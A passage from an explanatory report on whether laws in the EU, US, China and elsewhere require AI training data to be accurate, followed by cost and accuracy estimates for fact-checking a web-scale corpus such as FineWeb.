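Completeness is no easier to judge. Ettinger and colleagues discarded about 96 percent of the web documents they started with. Whether the remaining data is complete depends on its intended use. Removing duplicates and pages in other languages does little harm to a model meant to write English prose, but it removes nearly all the data needed for a model that will answer questions in Maltese.

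### Whom Article 10 binds

Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems, and a general-purpose AI model does not count as high-risk merely because it is powerful or widely used. The Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which has applied since August 2025. Providers of these models must document where their training data came from and how it was filtered, including any measures for detecting unsuitable sources. They must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires the data to be true, representative or free of errors.

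Article 10 does apply when someone builds a high-risk system on such a model. For example, a software company that adapts a general-purpose model to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet the Article's requirements. If it trains the model further on 10,000 past applications, those applications clearly fall under the Article. If the model's developer sells its own recruitment tool, the developer is the provider and has the same duties. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk also counts as its provider, which could include an employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to screen CVs.

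It is less clear whether Article 10 also covers the original pretraining data. Paragraph 1 applies to systems "which make use of techniques involving the training of AI models", and a language model is a product of training. On that reading, the software company would be responsible for trillions of words it has never seen. On a narrower reading, a company that only writes instructions for an existing model would have developed its system without training, so paragraph 6 would apply and the requirements would cover only the testing data.

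The narrower reading is easier to enforce. Article 25 requires the suppliers of components, including models, to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs, but the provider can't correct a corpus with only a description of it. The provider can, however, test the tool on well-labelled job applications from the kind of employer that will use it. For such systems, Article 10 may therefore work in practice more like a rule about outputs than its wording suggests.

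### New dates and unfinished standards

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the legislature amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, there are now two dates:

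- 2 December 2027 for systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and credit;
- 2 August 2028 for systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market when the rules take effect have a grace period, which the amendments clarify, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Broadly, such a system comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 10 for years.

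According to the regulation's recitals, the postponement is partly due to late technical standards. A provider is legally presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aimed at making standards available by the end of 2026. The package included a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

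Two of the unfinished standards concern Article 10. One of them, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of data sets and was still under development in October 2026. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which correspond closely to the four criteria in paragraph 3. Davenport (2025), *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a presentation by the head of the working group, includes an outline from June 2025 that treats raw data separately from annotations. This separation is useful for hiring records, where a correct application can have a wrong label, but less useful for pretraining text, which has no annotations.

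The other draft, prEN 18283, covers bias and opened for public comment that month. Napolitano reports that it requires providers to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure of bias for each risk, and set the tolerable error before testing. The provider records all this in a "bias profile" in its technical documentation. Setting the tolerance first stops a company from running the test and then declaring whatever it found acceptable. But the company still chooses the measure, and it could choose either the 30-and-30 or the 40-and-16 standard for the same applicants. Napolitano also points out that job applicants have no right to see the profile, and that most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance.

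Some of this is hard to standardise. In the presentation, Davenport asks for help with measures of bias and explains that the working group was not standardising the exception for sensitive data, partly because its members did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". The phrase "to the best extent possible" presents much the same difficulty.

The Official Journal lists only one harmonised standard under the Act so far, on quality management. The draft of that standard failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. Its public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, and it was listed in mid-October. If the bias standard moves at the same pace after its enquiry, it will be ready only shortly before December 2027, and the data-quality standard could well come later. The way these bodies work has also drawn criticism, and in November the European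 Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Omnibus was largely cosmetic and mainly allowed more time, leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. This is largely right for data quality, since the amendments did not change the wording of paragraph 3. Whether paragraph 3's demand is excessive will depend on how the missing standards define correctness.

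### The accuracy principle in the GDPR

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, without delay, any personal data that is inaccurate given the purposes for which they use it. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so the requirement covers a false claim that a named councillor took bribes, but not a false claim about the boiling point of lead.

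For personal data, the GDPR's accuracy principle reaches further than Article 10 of the AI Act, because it applies to both general-purpose models and high-risk systems and has no postponed start date. It also allows more for cost, since it requires reasonable steps while the AI Act requires what is possible. Individuals can enforce it through Article 16 of the GDPR, which gives them a right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected and incomplete data completed.

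The EU's Court of Justice judges the accuracy of personal data by the purpose for which it was collected. In *Nowak* (2017), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, a trainee accountant had asked to see his exam script. The Court held that wrong answers in a script are not inaccurate personal data, because the script exists to show what the candidate knew. The script would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed it up with someone else's. In *Deldits* (2025), the Court applied the same test to an entry in the Hungarian asylum register that listed a transgender refugee as female. If the register recorded gender to identify people, the relevant fact was the gender in which he lived.

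### Training data, model or output?

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set up a task force on ChatGPT after several of them opened investigations. In its May 2024 report, the task force distinguished the data that go into the system from the answers that come out. It observed that OpenAI processes the input data to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide factually accurate information.

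Read with *Nowak*, that remark could remove most of the accuracy principle's force for training data. If the purpose is to learn how people write, a page of false gossip about the councillor serves it as well as a true report. But developers also sell the models as services that answer questions, including questions about people, and a regulator may treat that as part of the purpose. The task force insisted that developers must comply with the accuracy principle despite the technical difficulties.

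Other regulators have applied the principle more directly to training data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has issued guidance on generative AI that tells them to verify the content of training data sets, including those obtained from others. The French regulator, the CNIL, applies the principle to the labels that annotators attach to people. The British ICO, whose law keeps the GDPR's wording, expects developers to know what their data about people consist of. It also says that how accurate a model's outputs must be depends on how people will use it, so a tool for writing fiction needs less accuracy than one that answers customers' questions. None of these regulators has set an acceptable error rate for a corpus, and checking each statement about each person on the web would go well beyond a reasonable step.

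Regulators disagree more sharply about the model itself, meaning the billions of numbers that training produces. In July 2024, the Hamburg data-protection authority said that a language model stores no personal data. Under that view, a person could demand the correction of an output or a training document, but not of the model. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious that December, concluding in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through questions, is insignificant. Regulators must decide this case by case.

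The Board's position fits the technical facts better, because models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including names and addresses. But the Board's test concerns data from the training set, so it doesn't obviously cover a criminal conviction that a model invents for the councillor. The invented conviction is easier to treat as a false output.

The regulators largely agree about outputs. The ChatGPT task force noted that users are likely to take answers about people as factually accurate, whether or not they are. It welcomed warnings that the answers may be wrong, but did not consider them enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. In April 2023 the Italian regulator had already told OpenAI to let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. Complaints about chatbots have also focused on invented details about named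 people.

Correcting an output is difficult because the same false claim may reappear when a user words the question differently. In its guidance, the CNIL favours retraining a model where this is proportionate, and accepts measures such as output filters where it is not. A filter that blocks every answer about the councillor would stop the false conviction from appearing, but would also block her voting record. It would change neither the model nor the gossip in its training data.

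## What do the United States and other countries require?

The US federal government has no general rule requiring training data to be true, but it sets conditions for the models it buys. President Trump issued the main ones on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" on the private market, but it obliges agencies not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It sets no accuracy or neutrality requirements for models that agencies don't buy.

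### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Agencies may buy only large language models "developed in accordance with" two "Unbiased AI Principles". Both principles mostly describe how the finished model should behave, despite the word "developed".

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The model must also "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Because the duty to be truthful covers only these prompts, it avoids much of the difficulty that novels and sermons cause for a rule about training data. A model may write a ghost story, or argue for a flat Earth in a debating exercise, because the user hasn't asked for facts.

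The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

The word "intentionally" makes the developer's purpose matter. If a model favours one party's tax policy only because most of the tax essays in its corpus did, the developer has not broken the ban on encoding judgments, though an agency might still decide that the model isn't a neutral tool. A developer that told the model to favour that policy, and published the instruction, could also avoid breaking the ban, because users could find the judgment. The order supports this reading by letting vendors meet the transparency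 requirement by disclosing their specifications, test results or system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

The order's preamble gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other groups. A third gave the answer that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Only the first is plainly a factual error. The second is unequal treatment, and the third is a moral judgment that historical records cannot confirm or refute. The first two also concern images, although the principles apply only to models that generate language.

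The preamble also counts the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory" and unconscious bias as part of DEI. Yet a model that refused to explain research on unconscious bias would fail the truth-seeking principle. The two principles are compatible only if "incorporating" a concept means relying on it rather than describing it. Gligorić and colleagues found that classifiers draw this distinction poorly.

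### What vendors must disclose

The order left the details to the White House budget office. Vought supplied them on 11 December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, which repeats both principles but drops the reference to DEI. It covers any language model that an agency buys, for any purpose. It exempts models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence. It also exempts national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them.

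New contracts must include terms on compliance with the principles. Agencies should add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. They also had until 11 March 2026 to create a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles.

Every request for bids must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system "and/or" data card, meaning a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product;
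- tutorials or other guidance for users;
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles.

None of these has to address whether the training data is true. The memorandum notes that vendors rarely produce all three types of card, so a vendor could supply a system card and no data card.

An agency may ask for more, especially if the public will use the model. The enhanced list covers training activities that affect the "factuality and grounding" of outputs, the system prompt, and the kinds of output that filters block. Agencies can also request the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of matching prompts on political topics, and details of any changes made by a reseller. The list also covers training that took place outside the United States and changes made to comply with regulation "from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". Read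 literally, that phrase includes U.S. states such as California as well as foreign governments such as China's.

This is as close as the memorandum comes to regulating training data. An agency can ask what the developer did to make the model factual, but the memorandum sets no standard, sample size or pass mark for the training data. A vendor could admit that it never checked its web text for truth and still comply if the model's answers were good enough. Under the memorandum, agencies should also avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable.

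The memorandum tells agencies to label certain requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The label can also help the government sue under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for public money. But the memorandum applies the label to the requirements in "(a) and (b)", apparently the minimum and enhanced lists of documents. On that reading, failing to hand over a model card is a material breach, but an untruthful answer from the model is a material breach only if the agency writes that into the contract.

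The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. If it expires, agencies would still have to buy compliant models because the order has no expiry date, but they would have no central guidance on how to identify them.

### The GSA clause, from draft to contract

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, tried to turn the principles into standard contract language. Its clause, 552.239-7001, mainly protects government data but also covers model behaviour. The terms on behaviour changed twice in 2026.

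| Version | Truthfulness | Neutrality | Cost of removing a non-compliant system |
|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system is truthful | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it is neutral and nonpartisan; DEI named as a dogma | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap |
| June draft | Contractor must "ensure" the model is truthful | Contractor must "ensure" it is neutral and nonpartisan; DEI no longer named | Contractor pays after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a cap set for each contract |
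| Final clause, October | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, accurate and objective answers | No express duty, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | Contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was in some ways stricter than the order it implemented. It applied the principles to AI systems in general, including image generators. It banned intentionally encoded ideological judgments without the order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily find. It also left out the "reasonable period to cure" that the order promised vendors before they had to pay for removing a system. It required the contractor to check outputs regularly against "verified factual sources" and let GSA run its own secret benchmarks at any time.

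GSA narrowed most of the clause in June, but the provisions on unbiased AI became stricter, the only area to do so according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The contractor would now have to "ensure" compliance, with no allowance for commercial practice. In return, contractors would gain some protection against arbitrary decisions. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government would have to disclose enough for the contractor to understand a finding of non-compliance and respond to it.

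The June draft also listed ways in which a contractor might embed partisan judgments in a model, and the first was "training data selection". Of the federal texts, this comes closest to a rule about training data, but the test was the purpose of the selection, not the truth or balance of the resulting corpus. A developer might remove a partisan news site because it often invents quotations. The site's readers may call that choice political, and an official would have to work out the developer's motive. A developer that kept everything could avoid the accusation, but it would be training on the invented quotations.

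### What contractors objected to

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that nobody could meet the absolute standard of "must be truthful" because hallucination and factual error are inherent limitations of current models. Han Kun made much the same argument against China's first draft in 2023. The objection is right about the wording, since one wrong date would have been a breach, but it is hard to imagine an agency ending a contract over that.

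The Coalition also called the terms "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" subjective and asked for testable criteria, warning that contracting officers would otherwise enforce the clause inconsistently. This objection is only partly right, because a vendor can measure whether a model treats matching political prompts alike, as Vought's memorandum suggests. But neither the memorandum nor the draft clause set a passing score for neutrality, so a vendor could report a result without knowing whether it had complied.

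A more serious problem was that most contractors adapt or use models built by other companies, so they would have been liable for behaviour that comes largely from training data they have never seen and cannot change. The draft let them show diligence by passing the terms down to the model's developer or getting a signed attestation from it. The Coalition replied that large developers sell on standard terms and do neither for individual customers. Another association, PSC (2026), called the passed-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. EU companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model have a similar problem with Article 10, but EU law requires the supplier to give them information and technical access.

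Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were also among the critics of the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Their complaints included the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source models. Four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also raised the principles as one of their main concerns.

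### What survived in the final clause

GSA issued the final clause in late September 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets it change its contract terms before a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of supply contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product that includes one as a material feature, and when government data goes into or comes out of the model.

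The policy that GSA issued drops most of the neutrality wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it removes the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles". The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual prompts and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". This duty covers training, but only as a rule about process. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty has its own "must", so it may apply without the "reasonable efforts" limit.

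Two parts of the old approach remain. The contractor still has to supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", though the clause no longer lists those principles. The government may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend the model at any time. The word "unsolicited" makes the last of these tests a little clearer. If an official asks for last year's unemployment figures and also gets a paragraph criticising capitalism, that paragraph is clearly unsolicited. But if she asks why home ownership differs between two neighbourhoods and the model mentions past discrimination by lenders, reviewers could disagree about whether that is relevant history or ideology.

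Commentators were mostly relieved. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, said "Hallelujah" and called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration with a political agenda could still interpret the remaining words broadly, but would have less opportunity to do so than before.

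Under the order, each federal contract for a language model must still include terms requiring compliance with both principles. The revised clause requires only reasonable efforts towards factual answers, so it doesn't obviously require neutrality. An agency that wants to follow the order closely may have to write its own neutrality term, and would then face the objections GSA had just tried to avoid.

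### State laws and "truthful outputs"

Several US states regulate AI sold to private customers, and the Trump administration regards some of these laws as a threat to truthful AI. On the day Vought signed his memorandum, the president signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It claims that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently.

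The order directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that require models "to alter their truthful outputs". It also directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, had until 11 March 2026 to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require such alterations.

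The legal theory is that a company deceives its customers when it changes a model's truthful answer and sells the altered one. Federal law bans deceptive commercial conduct, so under this theory it overrides a state law that requires the change.

The theory works best for plain facts. If a state required chatbots to give a false crime rate, a company could not comply without misleading people. The theory works much less well for the systems that discrimination laws usually concern. A hiring tool's ranking of applicants is a prediction. If it predicts the ratings of prejudiced managers, as the warehouse tool might, it can match those ratings accurately and still mislead the employer about the applicants. A provider could also adjust the ranking and tell the employer exactly how, and then it is hard to see whom the adjustment deceives.

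A president also can't cancel a state law by executive order. The FTC can interpret the statute it enforces, but its policy statements don't bind the courts, which would have to decide whether a particular state law conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The federal argument also doesn't concern the accuracy of training data.

### Accuracy and objectivity in other countries' laws

Outside China, the EU and the United States, binding accuracy requirements tend to be in privacy law. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act requires organisations to keep personal data "accurate, complete, and up to date" to the extent that their purpose requires. Brazil's data-protection law guarantees people the "accuracy, clarity, relevance and updating" of their data, according to need and purpose. Russia's personal-data law requires data to be accurate, sufficient and, where necessary, up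 to date. Like the GDPR, these laws cover only information about people.

India's accuracy duty is narrower. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires "completeness, accuracy and consistency" only if an organisation is likely to use personal data for a decision that affects the person, or to pass it to another organisation that will process it. The Act also excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, including many social-media posts. Under rules published in November 2025, the duty takes effect in May 2027.

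South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" systems to be able to explain, as far as is technically feasible, the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and to give an overview of the training data. An operator could meet the last requirement by accurately describing a poor data set.

In March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory asking platforms to label the "possible inherent fallibility or unreliability" of output from under-tested models. Platforms would thus warn users about errors rather than promise to remove them. An advisory has less force than a statute, but developers can meet this request.

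Russia's national AI strategy, as amended by presidential decree in 2024, uses language closer to China's. It defines "trusted" AI partly as technology developed with regard to the principles of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics. But the strategy guides state policy and does not set a test for developers' training data. Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, includes the integrity of information among its foundations, also as a general aim.

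The table compares the main provisions. Wording from Korean, Portuguese and Russian is in translation.

| Jurisdiction and text | Wording | What it regulates | Who is bound | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures, Article 7(4) | "Effective measures" towards "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Training data | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Binding; the detailed tests are in recommended standards |
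| EU, AI Act, Article 10(3) | "To the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" | Data sets for high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU, GDPR, Article 5(1)(d) | "Accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date" | Personal data | Organisations that decide how to use the data | Binding |
| US, Executive Order 14319 | "Truthful"; "neutral, nonpartisan tools" | Outputs, and developers' intentions | Federal agencies; vendors only through contracts | Binding on agencies |
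| US, M-26-04 | Documents sufficient to judge compliance with both principles | Information about models and training | Federal agencies; vendors only through contracts | Binding on agencies until December 2027, unless extended |
| US, GSA clause | "Reasonable efforts"; "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" | Design, training and configuration of models | Contractors whose contracts include it | Contractual, since October 2026 |
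| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act | "Accurate, complete, and up to date" | Personal data | Organisations that process the data | Binding |
| India, Digital Personal Data Protection Act | "Completeness, accuracy and consistency" | Personal data likely to affect a decision or to be passed on | Organisations that decide how to use the data | Statute; this duty applies from May 2027 |
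| Brazil, data-protection law | "Accuracy, clarity, relevance and updating" | Personal data | Organisations that process the data | Binding |
| Russia, personal-data law | Accuracy, sufficiency and, where necessary, currency | Personal data | Organisations that process the data | Binding |
| Russia, national AI strategy | Objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics | Development of "trusted" AI | State bodies | Policy set by presidential decree |

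## Can anyone check whether a web-scale corpus is true?

FineWeb, a large public corpus of English web pages, gives a good idea of what a check would involve. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets, took the pages from Common Crawl. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they reduced 96 snapshots of the web to 15 trillion tokens.

### What it would cost to check every claim

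Hugging Face's *fineweb* download page lists the number of documents in each snapshot, and these add up to about 24 billion. A sample of 10 billion tokens contains 14.9 million documents, so the average document has about 670 tokens, or roughly 500 words.

Many of these documents are repeats, because Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies within each snapshot but not between snapshots. When they tried removing them across all snapshots, 4 trillion tokens remained instead of 20 trillion. If the number of documents falls in the same proportion, FineWeb has about 5 billion distinct pages.

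The number of factual claims per page is harder to estimate. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract self-contained facts from news articles, and found about 14 per article in Russian-language state media and 24 in Ukrainian. News probably contains more facts than recipes or shop pages do, so ten per page seems a reasonable guess for the web as a whole, which gives a total of 50 billion claims.

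In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, a recent study from Japan, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid about $7.50 per claim to have three professionals judge 1,913 claims against web pages that software had already collected. At that price, checking FineWeb would cost $375 billion. Using one checker per claim would reduce the cost to $125 billion, but at ten minutes per claim, the checking would still take about 4 million working years.

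Automated checking is far cheaper. Penedo and colleagues ran a small classifier over all of FineWeb in 6,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $15,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. But their classifier only had to process the page itself, while a fact-checking system has to search for evidence and read it. At one cent per claim, which is probably too low for a system that makes several searches, the check would cost $500 million. At ten cents, it would cost $5 billion. The largest developers could afford $500 million, so the main question for automated checking is accuracy.

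Checkers could not settle every claim even with unlimited money. Those in the Japanese study had an average of nine candidate pages per claim, from government sites, newspapers, companies and other vetted sources. They still could not reach a verdict on 29 percent of the claims, and another 9 percent were opinions or other statements that cannot be true or false.

Whether a statement is true can also depend on the date. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46 percent of their questions could change over time, so they tied each verdict to a date. FineWeb's pages go back to 2013. A page from 2014 that names the prime minister was probably correct when it was written but may be wrong now. A rule requiring accurate data would have to specify which date counts.

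Estimating the overall share of false claims is much easier. A sample of 4,000 pages, the number of items in China's human check, would contain about 40,000 claims and cost $300,000 to check at the Japanese price. However, the estimate would be a wide range because some claims would remain undecided. In the Japanese study, the checkers refuted 13 percent of claims and could not decide 29 percent, so the share of false claims could be from 13 to 42 percent. A larger sample would not narrow that range. Those claims came from chatbot answers to questions about misleading social-media posts, so the percentages for ordinary web pages would be different, but the same difficulty would arise.

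### What quality filters measure

Developers do filter their data for "quality", but the filters mostly measure style, source and resemblance to other text.

Penedo and colleagues chose their filters by experiment. They trained small models on versions of the corpus that differed in one filter, and kept the filters that most improved the models' scores on tests of knowledge and common sense. Three of the resulting rules delete a page in these cases:

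- no more than 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation;
- at least 10 percent of its characters are in repeated lines;
- at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together these rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens. Like the first filters Ettinger and colleagues applied, they test a page's layout, not whether its claims are true.

Developers also score pages by their resemblance to chosen examples, as Ettinger and colleagues did. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3 to distinguish Wikipedia, books and WebText from ordinary web pages. OpenAI then favoured pages that resembled the first group, with some randomness so that a few low-scoring pages got in. WebText consisted of pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, so the filter partly measured how much a page resembled pages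 Reddit users liked.

The filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, probably comes closest to selecting for truth. Penedo and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3, rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept only pages that scored 3 or more, which cut the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The classifier matched Llama's ratings fairly well, with an F1 score of 82 percent. (F1 combines the share of qualifying pages that a classifier finds with the share of its selections that qualify.) But the classifier learned from a model's ratings of educational value, which nobody checked against the facts.

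This filter helped. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57 percent on a test of science questions, compared with 46 percent for one trained on FineWeb. Educational pages may well contain fewer errors than average, and they certainly contain more of the material that exams cover. But the improvement reflects the corpus as a whole and doesn't show whether any particular page is accurate. The filter would probably give a high score to an old lesson plan that teaches the myth that different parts of the tongue taste sweet and sour.

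Hugging Face concedes in a longer account of its *FineWeb* project that "high quality" is "not a very well defined term" and that people cannot always recognise it by reading documents. In one of the team's experiments, removing copies across all snapshots deleted 90 percent of the text from one 2013 snapshot, but the deleted text trained better models than the text that remained.

### How accurate automated fact-checkers are

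In tests on real-world claims, recent systems usually reach the right verdict about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) tested AI agents on 491 claims collected from fact-checking organisations. The agents searched a store of documents and labelled each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". With written procedures based on the news agency AFP's guidelines, they were right 69 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model. Without the procedures, accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points lower.

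Even when Niwa and colleagues gave six models the relevant part of the page that the human checkers had used, the models agreed with the humans on only 65 to 75 percent of claims. All six did worse on claims that directly answered a question than on side details.

Accuracy also varies widely with the kind of claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on four collections of claims. The best system scored about 70 percent on expert-written claims about biomedical research and 71 percent on general claims from the web, but no system exceeded 45 percent on climate claims checked against Wikipedia.

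For climate posts on social media, simple models that saw only the wording of the claim reached 62 percent, while no system that looked up evidence did better than 40 percent. Because the posts used everyday language and the evidence consisted of scientific abstracts, searches often returned irrelevant papers, which misled the systems. Giving models the correct evidence instead of what they had found raised their accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the four collections. Most of these models were old, but Usmanova and colleagues also tried a leading commercial model, which also did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

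Political claims are particularly hard to check. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models could reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without web search or supplied text, standard models had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Web search improved the scores moderately. When the models were given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, including the verdicts, the best score rose to 0.90.

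Models can therefore apply an existing fact-check quite reliably. A developer could search its corpus for claims that professionals have already refuted, although the search would also find pages that quote those claims to rebut them. The larger problem is that professionals have checked so few claims. DeVerna and colleagues collected about 25,000 verdicts from PolitiFact's first 18 years, or one for every 2 million claims that FineWeb is estimated to contain.

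Newer models do better when the evidence is clear. In *LiveFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 83 percent of false claims when the documents it received contradicted them, and nearly all its misses came from excessive caution. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that chatbots correctly answered an average of 88 percent of questions about recent news, and the top four exceeded 90 percent.

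These scores still fall when the evidence is harder to find. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 answered 89 percent of questions correctly when the evidence was clean and 78 percent when it was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 83 to 79 percent. Both this study and the news study tested question answering, which is related to fact-checking but not the same task. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. A checker that is right 90 percent of the time on ordinary web claims therefore seems possible, though optimistic.

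### What a small error rate does to a large corpus

Suppose 5 percent of FineWeb's 50 billion claims are false, and a checker is equally accurate on true and false claims. The last column of the table shows how often the checker would wrongly flag at least one claim on a page with ten true claims, if its mistakes were independent.

| Accuracy | False claims caught | False claims missed | True claims wrongly flagged | Flags that are wrong | Fully true pages with a wrong flag |
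|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.9 billion | 625 million | 11.9 billion | 86% | 94% |
| 90% | 2.25 billion | 250 million | 4.75 billion | 68% | 65% |
| 99% | 2.48 billion | 25 million | 475 million | 16% | 10% |

If a checker were 90 percent accurate, about two out of three claims it flagged as false would be true, because true claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1. A developer that deleted every page with a flagged claim would lose most of its accurate pages. If false claims were spread evenly, the remaining pages would still contain roughly 60 million of them.

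A checker is more likely to misjudge a claim when good evidence is hard to find, so the pages it wrongly flags would probably most often be about local history, recent discoveries and subjects that few people write about in English. Losing these pages would also harm a corpus most, because few other pages contain the same information.

Copying between websites can cause the opposite mistake, which is accepting a false claim as true. A checker that uses the web as evidence relies on much the same material it is supposed to check. An invented quotation will look well supported if a thousand sites have copied it. Restricting the evidence to approved sources, as Niwa and colleagues did, reduces this risk but leaves more claims undecided.

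Deleting only the flagged sentences would keep more of the text, but it would leave some pages incoherent. It also wouldn't solve the problem of reported beliefs. If a checker flagged "cinnamon does the same job" in the diabetes forum post, deleting that clause would leave an accurate sentence about the father unfinished.

### Errors in small, curated data

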